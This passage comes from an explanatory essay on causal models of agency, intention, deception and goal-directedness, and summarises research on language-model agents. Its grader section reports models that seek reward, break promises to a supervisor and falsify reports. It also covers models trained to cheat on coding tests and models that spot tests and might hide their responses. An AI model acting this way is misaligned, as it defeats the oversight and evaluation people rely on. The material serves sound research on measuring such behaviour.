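The simulation is far from a group of AI agents in other ways too. The modellers wrote down every citizen's utility, drew the borders and assumed that everyone reaches an equilibrium. Nobody knows whether agents built on language models have utilities, or what those utilities would be. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that agents learning at the same time may cycle through strategies without settling, and they discuss language models only as a possible application. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls discussion of emergent collective agency quite speculative, and its authors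 knew of no example among advanced AI agents.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked groups of ten language model agents to guess numbers that add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they have to take on different roles. Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information about the group's next step that the agents' current guesses provide jointly but not separately. Groups with plain instructions showed synergy but little coordination towards the target. Groups whose agents were given distinct personas and told to think about what the others might do developed stable, complementary roles.

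This is evidence of organization, which a collective agent would probably need. But Riedl's measures use records of what the groups did, and they test whether the whole is more predictable than its parts, not whether one goal explains its behaviour. For the causal test, an experimenter would change the rules of the game, for example by starting to count one agent's guess twice, and see whether the rest of the group learned to compensate as a single player would.

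Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a team of copies of one model, all working towards the same goal, often behaves differently from that model working alone. They asked Anthropic models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The models worked either alone or in a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs the model built alone. With the older Opus 4.1, the difference was about 5 points.

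Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, because agents kept to their assigned parts and were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. Giving one agent responsibility for the whole program's safety, together with a written safety specification, brought the teams' results back into the range of a single agent's.

So a diagram that replaced the ordinary team with one copy of the model would predict the wrong trade-off between lives and money. The team could still be a collective agent with its own priorities, such as one that cares more about cost. To find out, an experimenter could vary the price of treatment and see whether the team's programs changed the way a single decision-maker's would if its priorities were fixed. If they changed erratically, or not at all, the team would be more like the country with a random dictator.

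## Which outcomes an action is for

The teams of AI agents whose programs missed so many cases of sepsis may have been trying to save money, or the misses may have just happened while each agent kept to its own part of the work. The difference matters for predicting what the teams would do next, because a team trying to save money would probably look for another way to do it if someone blocked this one.

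An agent can want an outcome as an end, want it as a means, or merely foresee it. The mouse wants cheese as an end and wants to be on the right as a means, because the cheese is usually there. It also foresees that it will leave tracks, but has no use for them. An agent intends the outcomes it wants in either way, so the mouse intends to be on the right and to get the cheese, but not to leave tracks.

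### If it would happen anyway

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were going to burn regardless.

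Their definition refines one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. An agent with policy π intends to affect a variable X if there are an alternative policy π′ and a set of variables Y, which includes X, such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with every variable in Y set to the value it would have had under π),

and no smaller part of Y has this property. For the mouse, π is going right, which is worth 0.70, and π′ is going left.

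| What stays as if the mouse had gone right | Value of going left | As good as going right? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | No |
| Its position | 0.70 | Yes |
| Whether it finds the cheese | 0.70 | Yes |
| Its tracks | 0.30 | No |

So the mouse intends to affect its position and whether it finds the cheese, but not its tracks.

The definition uses a set of variables because an agent may have several reasons. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, so the bomb is worth 100, ignoring the risk of prison. If only one of them were going to die anyway, Louis would get only 50 by not planting it. He would do as well without the bomb only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends both deaths. If Rufus's death were worth 100 and Sibella's nothing, Rufus's death alone would be enough,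 and Sibella's would be a side effect.

Which outcomes an agent intends to affect can depend on which alternatives the modeller considers. Suppose a donor can pay for five schools and four clinics, pay for two schools and five clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to the donor and running either programme costs 1, so the programme with five schools is best, with a value of 8. If those five schools were going to exist anyway, the donor would prefer the other programme, which would then be worth 9. The schools therefore pass the test by themselves, and the donor seems not to intend to affect the clinics. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the donor intends to affect both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives to the modeller, and suggest comparing the action with a default such as doing nothing, or with what society would regard as the moral choice.

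Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the variables in the model. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can reach five other people. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person intends the collision but not the death. If the model has only a variable for his death, and the death stops the trolley, the person intends the death. The model with separate variables seems better because it also covers what the person would do if the man were sure to survive the collision.

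### Lucky outcomes

A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death. To capture this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent who intends to affect a variable intends it to take the best value the agent considers possible.

Ward and colleagues object that the agent may be unable to bring about the best value. Suppose a program recommends videos to maximize watch time, and watch time is highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, which the program cannot cause. Under the added condition, the program intends the user to watch by falling asleep, but not the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause.

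Their own version therefore attaches intentions to particular circumstances, meaning particular values of the random inputs. Going left is worth 0.40 less to the mouse than going right. Suppose a mouse that goes left is guaranteed the cheese whenever going right would have taken it, without a slip, to cheese on the right. This guarantee adds 0.675 to the value of going left, which is more than 0.40, so the mouse intends to find the cheese in those circumstances. If the guarantee instead covers the circumstances where a mouse going right would have slipped left and found cheese there, it adds only 0.025, so the mouse doesn't intend to find the cheese that way.

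This result seems right, but adding an irrelevant variable to the model can change it, and such a variable shouldn't affect what the mouse intends. Suppose the model also includes whether it is raining, which has a probability of 0.58 and affects nothing. The rainy runs without a slip now add 0.3915, just short of 0.40, and the lucky slips in the rain add another 0.0145. Neither is enough alone, but together they are, so the lucky finds now count as intended.

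### Intention and control

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome's variable, X, lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node. They also prove that for every graph with such a path, there is some model in which the agent intends the outcome. An instrumental control incentive has the same graphical criterion but a different definition. The test for an incentive keeps the agent's decision and gives X the value it would have had under a different decision, whereas the test for intention changes the decision and keeps the value of X.

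They can therefore give different results for the same model. Suppose, in the lecturer example, that being able to watch a lecture again is worth 15 points instead of 5. The lecturer now puts the lecture online, attendance falls to 60 percent, and the average result is 85, compared with 80 offline. Attendance has an instrumental control incentive, because the average would be 95 if attendance had stayed at 80 percent. But the lecturer accepts the fall in attendance without intending it. If attendance were going to fall anyway, an offline lecture would yield an average of only 70, so the lecturer would have even more reason to go online.

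Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he didn't intend to kill anyone by crashing. Ward and colleagues therefore apply their definition to the agent's own model of the world, and prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in that model.

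### Testing AI systems

An AI system's model of the world is hard to examine directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is certain. This version agrees with the other one if the agent always adapts optimally and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The condition about defaults matters when two actions are equally good. If someone carries the mouse to the right on every run, going left becomes only as good as going right, and a mouse that kept going right out of habit would seem never to have cared where it ended up.

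Ward and colleagues' first application is to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. This program carried on to the end of the level even when a coin was put directly in front of it, which suggests that it hadn't been going there to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, since they couldn't check every combination of outcomes. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

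They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help. In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple". When it learned that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it steered the user to "monkey" first and then moved on.

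The test gave a strange result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than make it certain that the user would know how to make C-4. A better test would name C-4 in both requests and vary only whether the user already knew how to make it. Each of these tests is a single conversation, so they are more useful as examples of the method than as evidence of what GPT-4 intended.

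A definition of intention also helps to define deception. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Toni and colleagues say that an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe. They define belief by behaviour too. An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. Suppose a keeper knows that the cheese is on the right and rubs some on the left wall. The keeper deceives the mouse if they do this to lure it to the left, but not if they only wanted to wipe their hands, even if they foresaw the mouse's mistake.

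### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Without experiments, we can learn little about an agent's goals from its behaviour. For each of several possible goals, the table shows the mouse's best choice on the usual floor and after the changes used earlier.

| What the mouse wants | Usual floor | Cheese moved | Ice treated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find the cheese | Right | Left | Left | Right |
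| To be on the right | Right | Right | Left | Left |
| To choose "right" | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| To find the cheese and have dry weather | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Nothing | Either | Either | Either | Either |

On the usual floor, every row is consistent with a mouse that goes right. By moving the cheese and treating the ice, we can tell apart the goals of finding cheese, being on the right and choosing "right". But no change to the floor can reveal whether the mouse also wants dry weather, because the mouse can't affect the weather. We also can't tell from its choices whether the cheese has a utility of 1 or 10.

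The constant utility in the bottom row is the hardest to exclude, because it makes any behaviour optimal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* requires an agent to respond to changes, which excludes the clockwork toy. But a mouse that follows the cheese around could still have a constant utility, since adapting is also optimal for an indifferent agent. The better reason to reject a constant utility is that it doesn't predict which behaviour the agent will choose.

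The simulation of polluting countries shows how far experiments can narrow the possibilities. In equilibrium, a country's pollution is

q = α/2 − δQ,

where Q is the world total, α measures the country's taste for its own pollution, and δ measures how much it minds the total, both relative to how quickly the benefits of its own pollution tail off. If a country produces 4 units when the total is 20, α could be 10 and δ 0.05, or α could be 12 and δ 0.1. Now suppose other countries' preferences change and the total rises to 30. The country should produce 3.5 units in the first case and 3 in the second, so its response reveals which pair is right. Jørgensen and colleagues estimated δ in this way, by changing only the preferences of foreigners. Yet even perfect data would give only these ratios, because doubling all the terms of a country's utility leaves its choices the same.

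### Utilities and their parts

If utilities are functions of the ordinary variables, as Jørgensen and colleagues argue with their bicycle example, the mouse's graph should end with whether it finds the cheese. Its utility is then a function that assigns 1 to finding the cheese and 0 to missing it, not a further event that finding the cheese causes.

This changes little for the mouse, because the only way to alter its utility is to give it cheese or take cheese away. But it can change what an agent seems to intend. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student who studies will get good grades, and the grades will get her a job. The grades and the job each add 10 to her utility, and studying subtracts 1. She would still study for the grades if she were sure of the job, but she wouldn't need to study if she were sure of the grades, because the job would follow. The grades are therefore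 enough by themselves, so no smallest set includes the job, and the student seems not to intend to get it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. If the student were sure of both that feeling and the job, she wouldn't study, but if she were sure of only one, she would still have a reason to. In Ward and colleagues' version, a separate utility node for the grades would also solve the problem. If utilities are only functions, there is no such node, so the modeller has to find a real variable that separates what the student enjoys about good grades from what the grades lead to. Jørgensen and colleagues themselves included a node for preferences in their model of the countries so that they could intervene on the citizens' preferences.

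The test for intention also doesn't distinguish ends from means, since the mouse intends both its position and the cheese. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* separates them by splitting total value into local terms. The local value of a variable is what it adds when its direct effects are already given:

u(x | effects) = u(x and effects) − u(effects)

For the student, the job contributes 10, good grades contribute another 10 given the job, and studying contributes −1 given the grades, for a total of 19. If asked how much she values good grades, she might say 20, but half of that is for the job. The mouse's position has a local value of zero because the mouse cares about it only as a means of finding the cheese. Once it is settled whether the mouse finds the cheese, it doesn't care where it is.

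The split is reliable only if the graph includes every effect that two variables share. For example, if an antibiotic causes a bad reaction in patients with a certain risk factor and the graph omits the reaction, giving these patients the drug will seem bad in itself. The condition is also a proposal about how an agent should value things, given what it knows about causes. The paper suggests using it to choose among the many reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour. This would rule out some of them, but it could attribute the wrong goal to an agent whose values don't follow the condition.

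### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Telling goals apart is a practical problem for language models. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that tries to get a high score from the grader and one that tries to do what its developers want will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about the grader. They describe the experiments more fully in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described what the grader rewarded but never how an AI model behaved. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of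 code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = (rate of a feature when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate when users want it and the grader doesn't).

Changing beliefs about only one party had given ambiguous results. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Setting two parties against each other reduces this problem.

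Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late stages in all three comparisons, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in some tests, but the results were mixed in others.

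They then used documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether an agent should finish a task at all costs or be honest. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task.

| Stage of training | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
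|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar pattern. The method also picked out models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This makes it more likely that the gap measures what it is supposed to, although the trend during training comes from a single run of one model.

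The experiment has the same form as moving the cheese. The experimenter changes the agent's beliefs about which actions lead to which results, then checks whether its policy changes accordingly. Højmark and colleagues refer to causal sensitivity and counterfactuals, but their main text contains no causal graphs and does not connect the work to influence diagrams.

The grader gap is the same whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it so that training leaves some other goal alone. The graphs suggest a further experiment to distinguish the two. In the terms used for discovering agents, a terminal edge would require the response to persist when approval has no further effects. One could therefore teach both copies that the grader's scores no longer influence training or deployment. If the gap disappeared, the model had probably wanted approval as a means to another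 goal.

All of this becomes harder if the model suspects a test. Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs through training partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as part of a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted. A model can observe signs of a test, and its policy can prescribe different actions depending on whether they are present. Experiments that the model recognises therefore reveal only what it does when it thinks it is being tested. A future model might also notice that someone had tampered with its beliefs and hide its response. The resulting gap of zero would be indistinguishable from that of a model with no interest in the grader.

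## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Suppose a mouse goes to the better side 51 percent of the time on every floor. When someone moves the cheese from right to left, the mouse's chance of going right falls from 51 to 49 percent. An experimenter who ran enough trials would find a terminal edge and call the mouse an agent, the same label a mouse that always goes to the better side would get. The procedure for discovering agents can't distinguish the two, and its guarantee doesn't cover the first mouse because it holds only for agents that adapt perfectly. Animals, people and AI systems all make mistakes, so a measure of how goal-directed they are would help.

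### Better than guessing

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how goal-directed a system is towards a given utility function. The more it helps to predict the system's behaviour to assume that it aims at that utility, the more goal-directed it is.

This requires predicting how an agent with that utility would behave. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that the agent could reach, from the worst to the best, because a single mistake would refute a prediction of optimal behaviour. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it. Using these policies assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

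When there is only one decision, an agent following such a policy that has observed s takes action d with probability

P(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]), summed over the available actions d′.

The number β is called the rationality parameter. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the agent picks the best action more reliably, and if β is negative, it favours the worse ones. With several decisions, the calculation works backwards from the last one, allowing for the mistakes the agent will make later.

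The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses whichever policy π* in this family best predicts the actual policy π:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ ( ln π*(D | observations) − ln(1 / number of actions) ) ], summed over the decisions D.

The first logarithm increases with the probability π* assigned to what the agent did. The second is the value a uniform guess would have achieved.

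On the usual ice, going right is worth 0.70 to the mouse and going left 0.30. If the mouse goes right 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting β is about 3.5, which gives "right" a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes right scores ln 2, or 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

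The score measures evidence. If a mouse goes right in eight runs out of ten, the best prediction makes that record about 7 times as probable as random guessing does. If the mouse goes right in all ten, the best prediction makes the record 1,024 times as probable.

A mouse that always goes left also scores 0.69, because a large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. The measure depends on whether the mouse's success rate could be an accident, and a mouse that always chooses the worse side isn't doing so by accident. One can give the score a minus sign in such cases.

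Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, since halving β compensates. If β were fixed at 1, the score would depend on the scale of the utilities. For example, with utilities of 1 and −1, a mouse that always chose the cheese would get an average logarithm of −0.13, which would improve to −0.018 if the utilities were doubled. The highest possible score depends on the task, because more decisions and more actions allow more evidence.

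If the utility is unknown, one calculates the score for every utility in some class and takes the highest. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse finds the cheese, there are three cases to consider: the mouse prefers finding it, prefers missing it, or is indifferent. Indifference scores 0 because it predicts what the mouse does no better than guessing.

How well the scores separate different goals depends on how varied the circumstances are. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side.

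| Behaviour | Score for finding the cheese | Score for being on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |

In the original example, where the mouse sees nothing, both goals give the same score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some variables d-separate an agent's decisions from its target, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. The mouse's position separates its choice from the cheese, so the mouse appears at least as goal-directed towards its position as towards the cheese. This helps an observer who can't wait to see an agent's long-term plans work out, because a goal for next week may already be detectable in how the agent influences tomorrow's events.

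### An agent beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the top right corner. The squares between these corners are a cliff and give a reward of −10, while all other squares give −1. Wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would take it 30% of the time.

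In the first experiment, the agent acted optimally except that it sometimes made a random move. The right-hand column gives the highest score that a search with a small neural network could find for any utility.

| Chance of a random move | Score for the actual reward | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

In the second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the goal covered up to four squares.

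| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to, although the score for the actual reward rises slightly from three goal squares to four. The best score found stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the actual reward does. The search can miss the best utility, so its results are only lower bounds. With one goal square, for example, the best score found is lower than the score for the actual reward.

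When the agent moves at random one time in ten, its score for the actual reward falls from 37.8 to 2.4, which seems a harsh penalty. This is probably because the measure is based on the assumption that an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but this agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. A system can therefore score low because its mistakes don't fit this pattern, even if it is usually trying to reach the goal.

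### Willing or able

MEG also doesn't distinguish a mouse that doesn't try from one that tries and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

The two measures give different results on the ice:

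| Mouse | Success | MEG | Use of abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Could always go right, but does so 80% of the time | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Always tries to go right, but confuses the sides 20% of the time | 0.62 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0.30 | 0.69 | −1 |

Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts and test a language model on each part separately to find out what it can do. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10 percent. The researchers first ask the model to estimate the height of one block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The simulated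 builder's performance is what to expect from the model if it estimated heights as carefully in the full task as it did for a single block.

A second task gives the model the blocks' heights and asks it to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while the environment sometimes changes the model's actions or inserts irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The fourth task combines the other three.

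Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using tasks with three to five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and both came close to 1 on the task of building a tower despite disruptions. No model clearly reached 1 on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building.

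The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so longer conversations don't fully explain the drop. Lack of ability doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when it also had to plan.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model and not just the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones, especially with five blocks, when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

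The method cannot detect when a model underperforms equally in the separate tests and in the full task, so such a model will seem to be using its full ability. The method also measures only how much the model pursues the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it might skip measurements because it is pursuing that goal instead.

### Newer models

The best models have improved considerably since early 2025. Later studies used different measures, so their results can't be compared directly with these scores.

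Some studies test whether an agent keeps to its goal over time. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents trading stocks in a simulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep to its assigned goal for up to 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but every agent drifted under some conditions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent models resist pressure well. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction, so a model's goal-directedness can depend on the work it takes over.

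Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models' errors are consistent. They split error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on programming and on science and safety questions. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned or acted for longer. They conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

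Error-incoherence is a poor substitute for a measure of goal-directedness, because it can rise as a system becomes more goal-directed. With squared error, a mouse that should go right and does so with probability r has an error-incoherence of r. A mouse that chooses at random therefore scores 0.5, while one that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.8, although the second is more goal-directed by either of the earlier measures. This effect can't explain the result about long reasoning, because the models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and acknowledge that consistent errors might dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

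### Looking inside

A system may pursue its goal faithfully and still do badly because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to detect this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, which they asked to navigate grids with walls. On 7 by 7 grids, 97 percent of its moves were optimal, compared with 79 percent on 15 by 15 grids. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of attempts, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

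They then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's "map" of the grid from its internal activity. The maps were blurry but placed the model and its goal within about two squares of their true positions on average. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many failures may come from an inaccurate map rather than weak goal-directedness.

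Some of these matches must be coincidences, because on an open grid two of the four moves are often equally good. The match rate was 88 percent on fairly open grids but only 37 percent in mazes, where coincidental matches are less likely. Changing the model's activity at a single layer also didn't change its moves, so it isn't certain that the model uses the map the researchers recovered to choose them.

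Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, hope to recognise goal-directedness itself from the inside. They compare two ways in which a policy could arise, and define its goal-directedness as

P(policy | someone picked a goal and optimised for it) / P(policy | someone picked the policy at random).

Suppose a corridor has five squares, and a policy assigns left or right to each. A policy chosen at random points right everywhere with probability 1/32. If someone puts cheese at a randomly chosen end and the mouse follows the best policy for reaching it, the probability that the policy points right everywhere is 1/2, which is 16 times as high.

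In larger problems nobody can calculate these probabilities, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart and convert its confidence into a ratio. In random worlds with ten states, goal-directed policies kept the agent in place less often, and this was the most useful clue for telling the policies apart. Xu and Rivera also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring either one random token in each text or every token. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to distinguish these versions, even on a second set of problems. But scoring one token is only loosely analogous to having a distant goal, and the classifier may have detected how much feedback the model had received.

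### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their counterexamples are weaker than they look. In one, a mouse can't find cheese because there is none, so moving at random is as good as any other policy. In another, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They worry that random behaviour then counts as optimal. But if every policy has the same expected utility, the MEG family contains only the uniform prediction, and every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a case. A score of 0 still seems right, since behaviour that can't affect an outcome is no evidence of aiming at it.

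They have a stronger point when they ask how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and might want it now or be content to get it later. The description can change the score a lot. In CliffWorld, the same policy scored 18.9 for the four-square goal and 35.4 for the best utility the search found. Any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. A language model's actions are the words it writes, so scoring it on its words alone would reveal little. Leaving out the variable an agent cares about makes the score too low.

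Another objection, from Rajcic and Søgaard, is that the calculation becomes intractable when two mice respond to each other, because each has to reason about the other's reasoning. One can still score each mouse by treating the other's current policy as part of its surroundings, but the result holds only while that policy stays the same.

They also doubt that examining a system's internals will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and found that a separate classifier failed to predict a network's task from its weights. Many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. However, classifying points is a goal only in a weak sense, and raw weights may be harder to interpret than the activity that Arghal and colleagues used.

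Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues largely agree, since they describe MEG as measuring the evidence for goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. Observers can still compare choices of variables by how well each choice predicts, as with the frames that Abel and colleagues describe.

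### From one situation to another

On the usual floor, the clockwork toy that always rolls right scores 0.69 for finding the cheese, the same as the mouse. A high score in one situation therefore doesn't guarantee goal-directed behaviour in another, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest also calculating MEG across interventions. If half the runs take place on a floor where the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse knows which floor it is on, the mouse still scores 0.69. The toy's score falls to 0 because it goes the better way only half the time.

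This helps only with changes that someone has tried. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's behaviour under untried changes, even if the agent always does what it believes is best. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works among its patients. Treatment A succeeds for 40 percent and treatment B for 60 percent, so it chooses B. Now suppose all patients start taking a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure.

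Only 40 percent of the patients had healthy blood pressure before. B worked for all of them and A for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would respond with healthy blood pressure, so if all patients had it, B's success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent, and A's anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Bellot and colleagues construct one causal model in which B works for 80 percent of patients and A for 20 percent, and another in which A works for 80 percent and B for 40 percent. Both models fit all of the AI's past actions and their outcomes.

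They also prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action after a change of this kind. Ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common. If 90 percent of the patients had started with healthy blood pressure, each range would be only 10 points wide. Otherwise, even an observer who knows what the AI wants, and that it pursues this without error, may be unable to predict its choice without knowing what it believes about the effects of blood pressure.

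## What an agent's choices reveal about its knowledge of causes

An observer could find out what the medical AI believes about blood pressure by telling it about various changes to the patients and seeing which treatment it then chooses. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent copes well with enough such changes, its choices reveal the causal relationships among everything that affects its utility. They conclude that an agent must have learned how its world works to be this adaptable.

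### A bet that reveals a belief

Suppose a mouse is on a dry floor, where it always lands on the side it chooses. It believes that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.2, so it goes left. Suppose also, for now, that we can tell the mouse things. We tell it that we will put the cheese on the right ourselves in a share *m* of the runs, chosen at random, and leave the cheese alone in the rest. If *r* is the probability the mouse gives to the right-hand side when nobody interferes, the probability is now

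m + (1 − m)r.

The mouse should switch to the right when this passes one half. With *r* at 0.2, that happens at *m* = 0.375, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. An observer who doesn't know *r* can raise *m* from zero until the mouse switches, then solve for *r*:

r = (0.5 − m) / (1 − m) = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2.

If the mouse goes right from the start, the observer puts the cheese on the left instead.

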